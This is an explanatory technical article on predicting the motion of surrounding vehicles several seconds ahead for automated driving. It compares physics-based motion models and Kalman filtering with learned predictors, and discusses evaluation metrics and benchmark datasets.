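# Predicting vehicle motion several seconds ahead: the limits of physics-based models and what learned predictors add

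## Why an automated vehicle predicts other vehicles, and how predictions are scored

Vehicle motion prediction, also called trajectory prediction or motion forecasting, estimates where the vehicles around an automated vehicle will be over the next several seconds. An automated vehicle needs these estimates because it cannot observe what human drivers plan to do. A car in the next lane may brake, turn off or change lanes, and the automated vehicle has to choose its own speed and path before that happens. Engineers call the vehicle making the predictions the *ego vehicle* and the number of seconds it predicts ahead the *prediction horizon*.

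Predictors fall into two broad groups. A *physics-based model* takes a vehicle's current state (its position, heading and speed, sometimes also its acceleration and how fast it is turning) and projects it forward with equations of motion. It does not account for the driver's intentions or the surroundings. A *learned predictor*, now usually a neural network, is trained on recorded traffic, so it can pick up regularities such as drivers slowing before a turn. Physics-based models take very little computation and are accurate over very short horizons. How much a learned predictor improves on them depends a good deal on how the improvement is measured.

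### Between perception and planning

Most automated driving systems work as a chain of separate stages (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, *Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Perception software turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of tracked objects. Prediction software extends each track into the future. The *planner*, which chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, uses those predictions to rule out paths that could end in a collision (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey). Some newer designs train all the stages together in one network.

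Prediction and planning are easy to confuse because both produce future positions. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by whose future they concern. Prediction usually yields several possible futures for each of the other road users, while planning usually yields a single future for the ego vehicle, which the vehicle then drives.

In *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) define the task as estimating P(Y | X), the probability of each possible sequence Y of a vehicle's positions over the coming seconds, given X, the positions of that vehicle and its neighbors over the past few seconds. Their network receives three seconds of history for the vehicle and its neighbors, which are the vehicles in the same or adjacent lanes within 90 feet (27 m) ahead or behind.

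Other predictors use different inputs. On one of its datasets, the network in *RetroMotion* (2025) receives only one second of history, but that history includes velocities, accelerations and vehicle outlines. The network also receives a map with road markings and traffic light states. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that a physics-based model typically uses only the last one or two observations.

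A predictor usually outputs a small set of trajectories, each with a probability. One trajectory is often too few, because a car in a lane marked for both straight travel and left turns may do either, and its past motion fits both until the driver signals or begins to turn. Each distinct future is called a *mode*. Entrants in a widely used competition on Waymo data submit six trajectories per vehicle, each with a likelihood, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes. In *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019) distinguish a path, which is a sequence of positions, from a trajectory, which adds the timing. The timing matters because two cars can safely cross the same spot five seconds apart.

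### Why several seconds

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that brakes at a steady 4 m/s² takes 13.9 / 4 ≈ 3.5 s to stop and covers 13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 24 m while braking. A half-second delay before the brakes act adds another 7 m.

Suppose the predictor has a horizon of one second. The ego vehicle covers about 14 m in that time, so a conflict ahead enters the prediction when only 14 m remain, 10 m less than the car needs to stop with gentle braking. Even if it began braking immediately, the car would reach the conflict point at about 33 km/h. Braking twice as hard would just about avoid the collision, but it would be an emergency stop. At 100 km/h the same gentle braking takes 7 s and 96 m, since doubling the speed doubles the stopping time and quadruples the distance.

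*A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) describes emergency braking systems that compare the time left before a collision with the time the vehicle needs to stop. A system that warns a human driver must add the driver's reaction time to the stopping time.

Turning left across traffic is harder than braking, because the ego vehicle needs to know whether an oncoming car 70 m away, or five seconds at 50 km/h, will hold its speed, slow down or turn. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) chose an eight-second horizon for Waymo's dataset, arguing that safe and human-like planning requires long forecasts.

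### Three families of predictor

Lefèvre and colleagues classified prediction methods by what each method assumes a vehicle's motion depends on, and their classification is still commonly used. They illustrate it with two cars at an intersection, a black one going straight and a blue one turning left.

- A *physics-based* model holds the speed and heading of both cars constant. The blue car's predicted trajectory runs straight on, because nothing in its current motion reveals the turn.
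- A *maneuver-based* model first identifies what each driver is doing. A maneuver is a recognizable driving action such as keeping a lane, turning or braking. Having identified a left turn, the model bends the blue car's trajectory to the left, but it works out each car's future separately.
- An *interaction-aware* model predicts the cars together, under the traffic rules. If the blue car has to give way, its predicted turn begins after the black car has passed.

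Physics-based models can't anticipate changes in motion caused by a maneuver or a slower car ahead, so Lefèvre and colleagues limit them to short horizons in their 2014 survey. Maneuver-based models account for maneuvers but treat vehicles as independent, an assumption that is least accurate at intersections, where priority rules make one driver's actions depend on another's. Interaction-aware models account for this dependence, but they were rare in 2014, and Lefèvre and colleagues judged them too slow for assessing risk in real time. Neural networks have since made it routine to use the motion of neighboring vehicles as an input.

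Rudenko and colleagues object that a single scale mixes how a method models motion with how much of the surroundings it takes into account. A method can use plain equations of motion and still respond to the shape of the road. When a network that uses a map and neighboring vehicles beats a constant-speed projection that uses neither, the gain may come as much from the extra information as from the learning.

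### Scoring a prediction

Researchers score a predictor by giving it the first few seconds of a recording and comparing its output with what the vehicle did next. For example, a car approaches a fork at 10 m/s. The predictor assigns a probability of 70% to trajectory A, which goes straight on at constant speed, and 30% to trajectory B, which bears left. The driver slows slightly and bears left. The table gives positions in meters forward and meters to the left of the starting point.

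| Time | True position | A: straight on | Error of A | B: bearing left | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (9, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 m | (10, 0) | 1 m |
| 2 s | (17, 4) | (20, 0) | 5 m | (18, 4) | 1 m |
| 3 s | (24, 8) | (30, 0) | 10 m | (25, 8) | 1 m |

*Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance over the horizon, here (1 + 5 + 10) / 3 ≈ 5.3 m for A and 1 m for B. *Final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the end, 10 m for A and 1 m for B. A benchmark averages these figures over many vehicles. If it scores only the most probable trajectory, this predictor's errors are those of A. The variants *minADE* and *minFDE* take the lowest ADE and FDE among the predicted trajectories, which are both 1 m here.

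Scoring only the best of several trajectories is generous, because choosing the best one requires knowing the true future, which no planner on the road does. BANet, the network that won the 2022 forecasting challenge on the Argoverse 2 dataset, had a final error of 4.61 m with one trajectory and 1.36 m with the best of six, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023). Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as they allowed more trajectories, regardless of how much confidence the network placed in the good one. Yet their table of baselines compares a constant-velocity model with one trajectory to networks with six, so part of the gap comes from the number of guesses.

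*Miss rate* is the share of cases in which no predicted trajectory ends close enough to the vehicle's actual position, usually within 2 m. Predicting only trajectory A would count as a miss, but predicting both A and B would not. A fixed 2 m threshold is lenient for a car moving slowly through a parking lot and strict for one at highway speed eight seconds ahead. Waymo's benchmark therefore loosens the threshold as speed and prediction time increase, and sets separate limits for sideways errors (the wrong lane) and lengthwise errors (the wrong speed).

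*Root mean squared error* (RMSE) squares each distance, averages the squares over all vehicles at a given moment and takes the square root, so large errors count more. If one car's final error is 10 m and another's is 2 m, the mean is 6 m but the RMSE is √((100 + 4) / 2) ≈ 7.2 m. In *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019) measured a five-second RMSE of 6.70 m and an FDE of 4.99 m for the same predictions on real freeway data. RMSE and FDE figures therefore cannot be compared directly.

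Another defect of RMSE is that it rewards predicting the average of a driver's options, even when no driver would choose that average. Deo and Trivedi give the example of an overtaking driver who may pull out to the left or to the right. The average of the two is to accelerate in lane, straight at the car in front. If half of all drivers take each branch of a fork, and the two endpoints are 10 m apart, a predictor that always picks one branch is exactly right half the time and 10 m off otherwise, so its RMSE is 7.1 m. A predictor that always picks the midpoint has a lower RMSE of 5 m, although nobody drives there.

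*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) avoids this by scoring the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. It is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability density at the true position, so lower is better. Suppose the predictor surrounds each endpoint in the table with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose standard deviation is 2 m in each direction. With 30% on B, the NLL at three seconds is about 4.6. It would be 3.7 with 70% on B and 8.0 with 1% on B, although minFDE is 1 m in all three cases. If the predictor were certain of A, the NLL would be 15.7.

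NLL values from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods because people may compute them differently. Mercat and colleagues obtained an NLL of 4.44 at five seconds for a constant-velocity model, while Deo and Trivedi had reported 7.76 for theirs, even though the RMSE of the two models differed by only 2 cm. Mercat and colleagues suspected a different formula, and could not tell whether the earlier figures were in meters or feet. The choice of unit alone shifts the score by about 2.4. NLL values are still useful for comparing methods when one team computes them all in the same way.

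Waymo's benchmark adds *mean average precision* (mAP), for which higher is better. It penalizes wrong trajectories that were given high confidence, and it averages over eight shapes of motion, so rare U-turns count as much as straight driving. In the experiment where minADE kept improving with more trajectories, mAP peaked at three trajectories for the shorter horizons and at six for the eight-second horizon. The benchmark also scores pairs of interacting vehicles jointly, which requires both trajectories to come from the same predicted future.

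All the distance measures are limited because a recording contains only one of the things a driver might reasonably have done. Caesar and colleagues give the example of a merge that a driver could make now or a little later. Both are valid, but a distance measure penalizes a prediction of whichever one is absent from the recording.

This is one reason to test in two ways. In *open-loop* testing, the software's output doesn't change the recorded scene, and the score measures how close the output comes to the recorded motion. In *closed-loop* testing, the output controls a simulated ego vehicle, whose movements change the scene that follows, and the score measures how well the vehicle drives.

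### The main datasets

The oldest dataset in regular use is NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), from a US Department of Transportation program of the same name. The Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) describes its best-known part. On the morning of June 15, 2005, eight cameras on a 36-story building filmed 640 m of the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles for 45 minutes as congestion built up. The catalog entry, *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*, lists three more sites, including the I-80 freeway in Emeryville, California. Prediction studies usually combine US-101 and I-80. The vehicle positions come from video and contain errors, so even a perfect predictor would have a measured error above zero.

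Later datasets come from sensors on moving cars and cover city streets. nuScenes (2019) has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each, and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 100,000 scenes from 1,750 km of road.

| Dataset | Place | Positions per second | History | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (US-101, I-80) | Los Angeles and Emeryville | 10 | 3 s | 5 s |
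| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 2 | 2 s | 6 s |
| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington | 10 | 5 s | 6 s |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | 10 | 1 s | 8 s |

The NGSIM row uses Deo and Trivedi's history and horizon, and the other rows follow the benchmarks' own rules. The nuPlan dataset, by contrast, was built to test planners and comes with a closed-loop simulator. Karnchanachari and colleagues collected its 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and left out night driving and heavy rain because both would have degraded the tracking. nuPlan's open-loop score averages errors over several horizons.

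Two choices by the dataset builders affect every result. First, the Waymo and nuPlan teams labeled their recordings afterwards, with software that could use later frames to correct earlier ones, so a predictor receives cleaner tracks in the benchmark than it would on the road. Second, the builders selected for difficult scenes. Wilson and colleagues write that "much of driving is boring," and they ranked candidate scenes by how unusual the motion and surroundings were. Ettinger and colleagues note that vehicles commonly drive straight at a constant velocity, and they favored vehicles that didn't when choosing which ones to score. A constant-velocity model performs badly on such a selection. Its error there is a fair measure of how it handles turns and merges, but overstates its error over an ordinary hour of driving.

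## Projecting a vehicle forward with a motion model and a Kalman filter

Physics-based prediction uses a *motion model*, a set of equations that calculates a vehicle's state a fraction of a second ahead from its current state. A *Kalman filter* combines this model with noisy measurements to estimate the vehicle's current state and the likely size of the error in that estimate. To predict, software starts from the filter's latest estimate and applies the motion model repeatedly, with no new measurements to correct the results.

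### The four standard motion models

The simplest model holds the velocity constant (CV). Its state is a position and a velocity along two fixed axes, (x, y, vx, vy). After a time step of T seconds the velocity is unchanged and the new position is

x′ = x + vx·T

y′ = y + vy·T

The constant-acceleration model (CA) adds the accelerations ax and ay to the state. Autoware.Auto's *Motion Model*, a page of documentation for open-source driving software, gives its update as

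x′ = x + vx·T + ½·ax·T²

vx′ = vx + ax·T

and the same for y. Descriptions of CA differ on whether its path can bend. Lefèvre and colleagues describe it as straight-line motion, which is true if the acceleration always points along the car's heading. Autoware.Auto stores the acceleration as separate x and y components, so a car with some sideways acceleration follows a parabola.

Cars in a turn follow something closer to an arc. The constant turn rate and velocity model (CTRV) therefore replaces the two velocity components with a heading θ, a speed v along that heading, and a yaw rate ω, which is how fast the heading changes. The heading after T seconds is θ + ωT, and the position is

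x′ = x + (v/ω)·(sin(θ + ωT) − sin θ)

y′ = y + (v/ω)·(cos θ − cos(θ + ωT))

The constant turn rate and velocity (CTRV) model moves a vehicle around a circle of radius v/ω, where v is its speed and ω is its turn rate. *A two-stage data association approach for 3D Multi-object Tracking* (2021) uses CTRV for cars, buses and trucks but keeps the constant velocity (CV) model for pedestrians, who can turn without moving forward.

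The constant turn rate and acceleration model (CTRA) also lets the speed change steadily. Altendorfer (2010), in *Observable dynamics and coordinate systems for automotive target tracking*, starts from the rates of change: x grows at v·cos θ, y grows at v·sin θ, θ grows at ω and v grows at a. Adding these up over T seconds gives a closed formula, which Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, write out. With θ′ = θ + ωT and v′ = v + aT, it is

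x′ = x + (v′ω·sin θ′ + a·cos θ′ − vω·sin θ − a·cos θ) / ω²

y′ = y + (−v′ω·cos θ′ + a·sin θ′ + vω·cos θ − a·sin θ) / ω²

Both turning models divide by the yaw rate, which is close to zero for most cars most of the time. The path itself has no problem there. As ω shrinks, the circle's radius grows and the arc straightens, until CTRV becomes

x′ = x + v·T·cos θ

y′ = y + v·T·sin θ

and CTRA becomes the same with v·T + ½·a·T² in place of v·T. The computer does have a problem, because the CTRA formula subtracts nearly equal numbers and divides the result by a tiny one. At a yaw rate of 10⁻⁸ radians per second, ordinary double-precision rounding is enough to misplace the car by something like half a meter. Programs therefore switch to an approximation below some small yaw rate. Altendorfer uses a Taylor expansion, which replaces the formula with the first few terms of a power series in ω.

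Justo Miro and colleagues use CTRA over very short times to correct the labels in driving datasets. A spinning lidar takes about 0.1 s per scan, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time, so a box drawn around the lidar points can be misplaced if the points and the label are from slightly different moments. CTRA is close to ideal for this correction because a vehicle's steering and acceleration change little in a tenth of a second.

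### Steering angles and tire forces

CTRV and CTRA treat speed and yaw rate as unrelated. In a real car they are linked, because a driver who holds the steering wheel still turns faster as the car speeds up and stops turning when it stops. A *bicycle model* includes this link. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and works out the turn from the steering angle δ of the front wheel. Bühren and Yang, in *On Motion Models for Target Tracking in Automotive Applications*, give the heading after one step as

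θ′ = θ + (T/L)·δ·v

where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The yaw rate is therefore v·δ/L. This helps with slow cars in particular. Noise in the radar readings can make a barely moving car appear to spin if the yaw rate is free to take any value, but in the bicycle model a car at a standstill can't change its heading at all.

The wheelbase of the car in front is unknown to the ego vehicle. Bühren and Yang point out that this hardly matters, because only the ratio of steering angle to wheelbase, δ/L, affects the path. A car with a 2.7 m wheelbase that is travelling at 10 m/s and turning at 0.2 radians per second has a steering angle of 0.054 radians. A tracker that uses a 3 m wheelbase will estimate 0.060 radians instead, but predict the same path.

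They also avoid the division by zero. Over each short step, they move the car in a straight line, using the speed and heading it would have halfway through the step. For a car driving around a circle of 50 m radius at 10 m/s, a single 5 s step ends about 2 m from the correct position, while fifty steps of 0.1 s end less than a millimeter from it.

More detailed models start from the forces on the tires, which depend on the car's mass, the load on each wheel, the tires' properties and the road's grip. Lefèvre and colleagues rule such models out for other people's cars because cameras, radar and lidar can't measure a car's internal parameters from outside. Force models are more useful for controlling the ego vehicle, whose parameters its engineers know. CV, CA, CTRV, CTRA and the simple bicycle model are *kinematic*, meaning that they describe motion without forces. For a car, they assume that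 each wheel travels in the direction it points, which is a good approximation in normal driving but not in a skid.

### One car under each model

In this example, a car starts at the origin, heading along the x axis at 10 m/s. It is speeding up at 1 m/s² and turning left at 0.2 radians (about 11°) per second, as it might on a tight bend. The table gives its predicted position in meters forward and to the left. CA here applies the acceleration only along the initial heading. The last row uses a bicycle model with constant steering angle and acceleration.

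| Model | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV | (10.0, 0) | (30.0, 0) | (50.0, 0) |
| CA | (10.5, 0) | (34.5, 0) | (62.5, 0) |
| CTRV | (9.9, 1.0) | (28.2, 8.7) | (42.1, 23.0) |
| CTRA | (10.4, 1.1) | (32.3, 10.5) | (51.6, 30.5) |
| Bicycle, constant steering | (10.4, 1.1) | (31.8, 11.4) | (47.4, 34.2) |

After one second all five positions lie within 1.2 m of each other, less than the width of a car, so the choice of model barely matters. By five seconds the choice largely determines the prediction, with CA and the bicycle model 37 m apart.

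CTRA and the bicycle model start with the same yaw rate and acceleration but predict final positions 5.6 m apart. CTRA keeps the yaw rate at 0.2 radians per second while the car speeds up from 10 to 15 m/s, so its path gradually widens. The bicycle model keeps the car on a circle of 50 m radius, so the yaw rate rises with speed. Autoware.Auto describes a constant turn rate as roughly a fixed wheel angle, and the two are exactly equivalent at constant speed.

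If the component version of CA is also given the car's sideways acceleration of 10 × 0.2 = 2 m/s², it predicts a position of (62.5, 25.0) after five seconds. That is much better than a straight line if the car really is turning, but still 12 m from CTRA's prediction, because this version keeps the acceleration pointing in its original direction while the car turns.

CA and CTRA also mispredict a car that brakes to a stop. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 2.5 s and 12.5 m. Beyond 2.5 s, the CA equation gives a negative speed, so the predicted car reverses and is back where it started at 5 s. A usable program has to hold the speed at zero after the car stops.

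### Which model tracks best

Schubert, Richter and Wanielik's *Comparison and evaluation of advanced motion models for vehicle tracking* (2008) is the usual reference for choosing among these models. They compared the models in several driving situations, estimating the vehicle's state with an unscented Kalman filter (explained below) that combined GPS positions with odometry, which measures the vehicle's own movement. For the true path, they used a satellite receiver with real-time kinematic (RTK) corrections, which can locate a vehicle to within centimeters. Altendorfer and Justo Miro et al. both report that CTRA performed best in this comparison, and both chose it partly for that reason.

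This test evaluated tracking, where new measurements kept correcting the estimate, so each model only had to predict the state from one measurement to the next. A model that does this well may still be poor at predicting five seconds ahead, because no measurements correct it and its assumption of a constant turn has to hold for much longer. The test also used odometry, but an automated vehicle has no access to the wheel sensors of the cars around it.

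Altendorfer simulated the harder task of tracking another car from a moving one. He generated 50 pairs of 20-second trajectories and fed noisy measurements, one every 40 ms, to three filters. The first two used a *white-noise jerk* model, which is CA with small random changes to the acceleration. The first filter estimated the other car's position, velocity and acceleration relative to the ego vehicle. The second kept the position relative but estimated velocity and acceleration over the ground, which cut the mean position error by a third. The third kept the second filter's coordinates but replaced the jerk model with CTRA, which cut the error by a further 7%. The choice of coordinates made more difference than the choice of model, even though the test favored CTRA because Altendorfer had generated the trajectories with CTRA plus some noise.

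A badly chosen coordinate frame can make simple motion look complicated. Bühren and Yang give the example of a car crossing 10 m ahead of the sensor at a steady 30 km/h. The car's velocity is constant, but its distance and angle from the sensor change nonlinearly over time, and a filter built on distance and angle has to follow those changes.

*Comparative evaluation of Kalman filters and motion models in vehicular state estimation* (2021) reports road experiments on both tracking and path prediction. The predictions were more reliable the more closely the model matched the vehicle's motion at the time, and they also depended on how well the filter had estimated the velocity. On this evidence, no single model is best in every situation. According to *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026), a constant-velocity model suits steady driving but handles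 sudden acceleration badly, while a constant-turn model suits bends but can have larger errors on a straight road at constant speed.

On a straight road, a turning model can predict worse than a constant-velocity (CV) model, even though it includes straight driving as a special case. The filter has to estimate the yaw rate from noisy positions and will rarely get exactly zero. If it wrongly estimates 0.02 radians per second, about 1° per second, the predicted path of a car at 25 m/s bends by ½ × 25 × 0.02 × 5² ≈ 6 m after five seconds, well over one lane width. A CV model avoids this error because it has no yaw rate to estimate. *Learning Vehicle Trajectory Uncertainty* (2022) makes the same argument for preferring CV to constant acceleration (CA), since a model with fewer quantities in its state is less sensitive to modeling errors.

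Engineers still disagree about which motion model to use. *Unscented Kalman filter design for curvilinear motion models* (Tsogas, Polychronopoulos and Amditis, 2005) describes filters built around turning models for car safety systems. *Evaluating Motion Model Hypotheses for Automotive Radar Tracking* (Andersson and Lundberg, 2026) compares a white-noise jerk model with a turning model. Many trackers run several models side by side instead of choosing one.

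### How a Kalman filter works

Every model above needs a starting state, which sensors don't supply directly. A camera or lidar gives positions with errors of perhaps tens of centimeters. Calculating speed from two positions taken 0.2 s apart can give a result that is wrong by several meters per second if each position is off by half a meter. A Kalman filter estimates speed more accurately by using the whole series of measurements.

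The filter stores an estimated state X and a *covariance matrix* P. The diagonal of P holds the variance (the squared standard deviation) of each state quantity, and the other entries describe how errors in different quantities are correlated, for example whether a car that is further ahead than estimated is probably also faster than estimated. The constant-velocity filter of Mercat and colleagues performs three steps for each new measurement.

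**Prediction.** The filter moves the state forward with the motion model, written as a matrix A, and enlarges the uncertainty:

X → A·X

P → A·P·Aᵀ + Q

Q is the *process noise*, an allowance for everything the motion model leaves out.

**Innovation.** The filter compares the measured position Z with the predicted one. A matrix H picks the position out of the state, and R is the covariance of the measurement errors:

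e = Z − H·X

S = H·P·Hᵀ + R

Here e is the *innovation*, the gap between measurement and prediction, and S is the covariance expected for that gap.

**Update.** The filter corrects the state by part of the gap and reduces the uncertainty:

K = P·Hᵀ·S⁻¹

X → X + K·e

P → P − K·H·P

The *gain* K sets the size of the correction. It is larger when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the measurement.

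For example, a filter tracking a car along a single axis might start a cycle with an estimated position of 0 m (standard deviation 0.5 m) and an estimated speed of 10 m/s (standard deviation 1 m/s). After 0.2 s, with an allowance of 1 m/s² for random acceleration, the predicted position is 2.0 m (standard deviation 0.54 m). The sensor then measures 2.6 m (standard deviation 0.5 m), so the innovation, the measured position minus the predicted one, is 0.6 m. The gain for position is 0.54, which moves the estimate to 2.32 m and cuts its standard deviation to 0.37 m. The gain for speed is 0.38 per second, which raises the estimated speed to 10.23 m/s. The filter can correct the speed without a speed measurement because a car found further ahead than predicted has probably been going faster than estimated.

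### Process noise and turning models

Mercat and colleagues point out that the name "constant velocity" is slightly misleading for such a filter. The filter treats velocity as nearly constant and models the driver's braking and accelerating as random accelerations with an average of zero. Process noise describes how large those accelerations usually are.

Setting the process noise is a compromise. With no process noise, the estimated uncertainty shrinks with every measurement and the gain falls toward zero, so after a few minutes of steady driving the filter would barely react when the driver braked. With too much, the estimate follows every measurement error, and the estimated speed fluctuates.

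The three steps are exact only when the errors follow bell curves and the motion model is *linear*, meaning that each value in the new state is a weighted sum of the values in the old one. CV and the component version of CA are linear, but CTRV and CTRA are not because they use sines and cosines. If the yaw rate is uncertain, the car's possible positions spread along a curved band, which a bell curve describes only approximately.

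An *extended* Kalman filter handles this by replacing the curved equations with their slopes at the current estimate. *Performance Evaluation of a Maneuver Classification Algorithm Using Different Motion Models* (2022) lists the slopes for both turning models. The approximation is good for small errors in the estimate and gets worse as they grow. The CTRV car in the table, for example, ends at (42.1, 23.0) after five seconds with a yaw rate of 0.20 radians per second. The slopes give the change in that position to within 10 cm if the true yaw rate is 0.22, but are off by 2 m if it is 0.30.

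An *unscented* Kalman filter picks a small set of states spread around the estimate, moves each one forward with the full equations instead of their slopes, and computes a new average and covariance from where they end up. In principle, this is more accurate when the equations curve strongly. In the road experiments of *Comparative evaluation of Kalman filters and motion models in vehicular state estimation*, though, the extended and unscented filters estimated a vehicle's state with roughly the same accuracy, and the extended filter was generally faster. The accuracy was similar because consecutive measurements are so close together that the equations hardly curve between them.

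### Predicting without measurements

Prediction uses only the first of the three steps, because the other two, computing the innovation and updating the estimate, need measurements that don't exist yet. The program repeats the prediction step and reads off a position and a covariance at each future moment. Plotted on a map, the result is a line of points surrounded by ellipses that grow with time.

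Projecting a position forward from speed and direction, with no outside fix to correct it, is what navigators call *dead reckoning*. Bühren and Yang use the term for how an ego vehicle estimates its own position from its speed and steering sensors. The error in that estimate grows without limit, but they show that it does not harm the tracking of other cars. The sensors measure each car relative to the ego vehicle, so the ego vehicle's error shifts every position equally and cancels out. The error in predicting where another car will be in five seconds does not cancel in this way.

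The process noise determines how fast the ellipses grow. Suppose the filter knows a car's position and speed perfectly, and the car then receives a random acceleration with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², redrawn independently every 0.2 s. An acceleration a lasting T seconds moves the car ½·a·T² during its own interval. It also leaves the car with an extra speed of a·T, which adds another a·T² in every later interval. Early accelerations therefore matter most. Adding up the variances over n intervals gives

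variance of position = σ²·T⁴·n(4n² − 1)/12

where σ is the standard deviation of the acceleration. One second is 5 intervals and gives a variance of 0.066 m², or a standard deviation of 0.26 m. Five seconds is 25 intervals and gives 8.33 m², or 2.9 m.

| Time ahead | Speed | Position, acceleration redrawn every 0.2 s | Position, one acceleration throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.45 m/s | 0.26 m | 0.5 m |
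| 3 s | 0.77 m/s | 1.3 m | 4.5 m |
| 5 s | 1.0 m/s | 2.9 m | 12.5 m |

All entries are standard deviations, and the speed column assumes that the acceleration is repeatedly redrawn. Under that assumption, making the horizon five times longer makes the uncertainty in position eleven times larger. The last column assumes that the car keeps one random acceleration for the whole time, as when a driver brakes steadily for a red light. The uncertainty in position at five seconds is then four times larger than with redrawn accelerations, which partly cancel each other.

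A real filter also starts from an imperfect estimate. A standard deviation of 0.5 m/s in the starting speed contributes a standard deviation of 2.5 m in position after five seconds, and raises the total from 2.9 m to 3.8 m.

Lefèvre and colleagues describe two other ways to predict with the same motion models. The one that needs the least computation projects a single path and ignores the uncertainty, which they consider unreliable beyond about one second. The most flexible, *Monte Carlo simulation*, draws many random accelerations and steering angles, projects a path from each, and discards paths that would need more sideways grip than a car has. Unlike a Kalman filter, it allows the distribution of possible positions to take any shape, including separate clusters for a left turn and a right turn.

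### A filter fitted to freeway traffic

Two constant-velocity filters can give quite different results because the designer is free to choose the process noise. Mercat and colleagues found that published papers often used such a filter as a baseline without stating its settings, so they fitted one to the NGSIM freeway recordings and released the code.

The filter uses only positions. It runs all three steps on three seconds of history, sampled at five positions per second, and then runs only the prediction step, 25 times at 0.2 s each, to cover the next five seconds. An optimizer adjusted the process noise, the measurement noise and the filter's starting values to minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL) averaged over those five seconds. Neural networks are trained with the same kind of fitting, but this filter has only a handful of parameters. The test set had more than 1.5 million overlapping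 sequences.

| Time ahead | RMSE | Mean distance (FDE) | Miss rate (2 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.75 m | 0.46 m | 2% |
| 2 s | 1.81 m | 1.24 m | 20% |
| 3 s | 3.16 m | 2.27 m | 44% |
| 4 s | 4.80 m | 3.53 m | 61% |
| 5 s | 6.70 m | 4.99 m | 71% |

The prediction is nearly always within 2 m at one second, but is usually off by more than that at five seconds. For comparison, Mercat and colleagues list another team's constant-velocity filter, which had an RMSE of 0.48 m at one second and 4.72 m at four. That team used a different selection of NGSIM data and ten positions per second. The difference between the two filters is large at first and almost gone by four seconds.

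Mercat and colleagues also checked the size of the filter's ellipses by averaging the predicted covariances over the test set and comparing them with the covariance of the actual errors at one, three and five seconds. The two matched well. The ellipses were long and thin. If the match is exact and the lengthwise and sideways errors are unrelated, the RMSE and NLL at five seconds imply standard deviations of about 6.7 m along the road and 0.7 m across it. A constant-velocity model on these freeways therefore usually predicts the correct lane but the wrong speed.

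The predicted uncertainty can be about right on average but wrong for an individual car, as Mercat and colleagues acknowledge. This filter gives every car the same ellipse, because the equations for P contain no measured positions and all cars share one fitted set of noise values and one starting covariance. A car cruising on an empty stretch gets the same five-second uncertainty as one closing on a traffic jam, which is too large for the first car and too small for the second.

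At five seconds, this filter's NLL is 4.44, while that of Deo and Trivedi's constant-velocity baseline is 7.76. If the older score was in feet, converting it to meters would lower it to 5.38, which closes only part of the gap. The rest might come from a different formula (leaving out the constant ln(2π), for example, shifts every score by 1.84) or from a real difference between the filters. Even with identical predicted positions, an ellipse half the right length and width raises the NLL by 1.6, and one twice the right size raises it by 0.6. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

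### Six guesses from a constant-velocity model

Because many benchmarks allow six predictions per vehicle, Mercat and colleagues also built a six-mode version of their filter. They changed the estimated speed and heading by random amounts, divided the resulting spread into six groups, and used the center of each group as the starting state for an ordinary constant-velocity prediction. Each mode's probability is the share of the spread in its group.

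In a search over settings, a standard deviation of 10% in speed and zero in heading gave the best results, so all six predictions follow the same straight line at different speeds. For a car at 10 m/s, they end roughly 40, 45, 48, 52, 55 and 60 m ahead after five seconds.

This cut the five-second miss rate from 71% to 30%, and the best of the six predictions had a final error of 2.28 m, compared with 4.99 m for the single prediction. But the model contained no new information about the drivers. The most probable of the six was slightly worse than the single prediction, with a final error of 5.14 m, and the NLL rose from 4.44 to 5.39.

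Deo and Trivedi's neural network had a miss rate of 44% on the same data. It also has six modes, but each corresponds to a maneuver defined in advance, such as a lane change to the left. Mercat and colleagues consider their result a strong argument against defining modes by hand. Most cars on a freeway stay in lane, so modes reserved for lane changes seldom come within 2 m. Six guesses at the speed cover the most common error of the constant-velocity model.

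## Why the error grows with the prediction horizon

Between one second and five, the average error of the constant-velocity filter fitted to NGSIM freeway traffic grew about elevenfold. Errors grow in this way for three reasons:

- The estimate of the car's present motion is slightly wrong.
- The driver brakes, accelerates or steers after the software has made its prediction.
- The driver has a choice, such as which way to go at a junction, that has not yet affected the car's motion at all.

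Better sensors and filters reduce errors in the estimate of the vehicle's current state. Information about the surroundings helps predict braking, because a red light or a slow car ahead is often visible before the driver responds to it. When the driver has given no sign of a choice, several futures remain possible, and a predictor can at best list them with sensible probabilities.

### Errors in the estimated state

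An error in the estimated position stays the same size as the prediction horizon grows. An error δv in speed adds δv·t to the position error after t seconds. An error δa in acceleration produces a speed error of δa·t, which adds ½·δa·t² to the position error.

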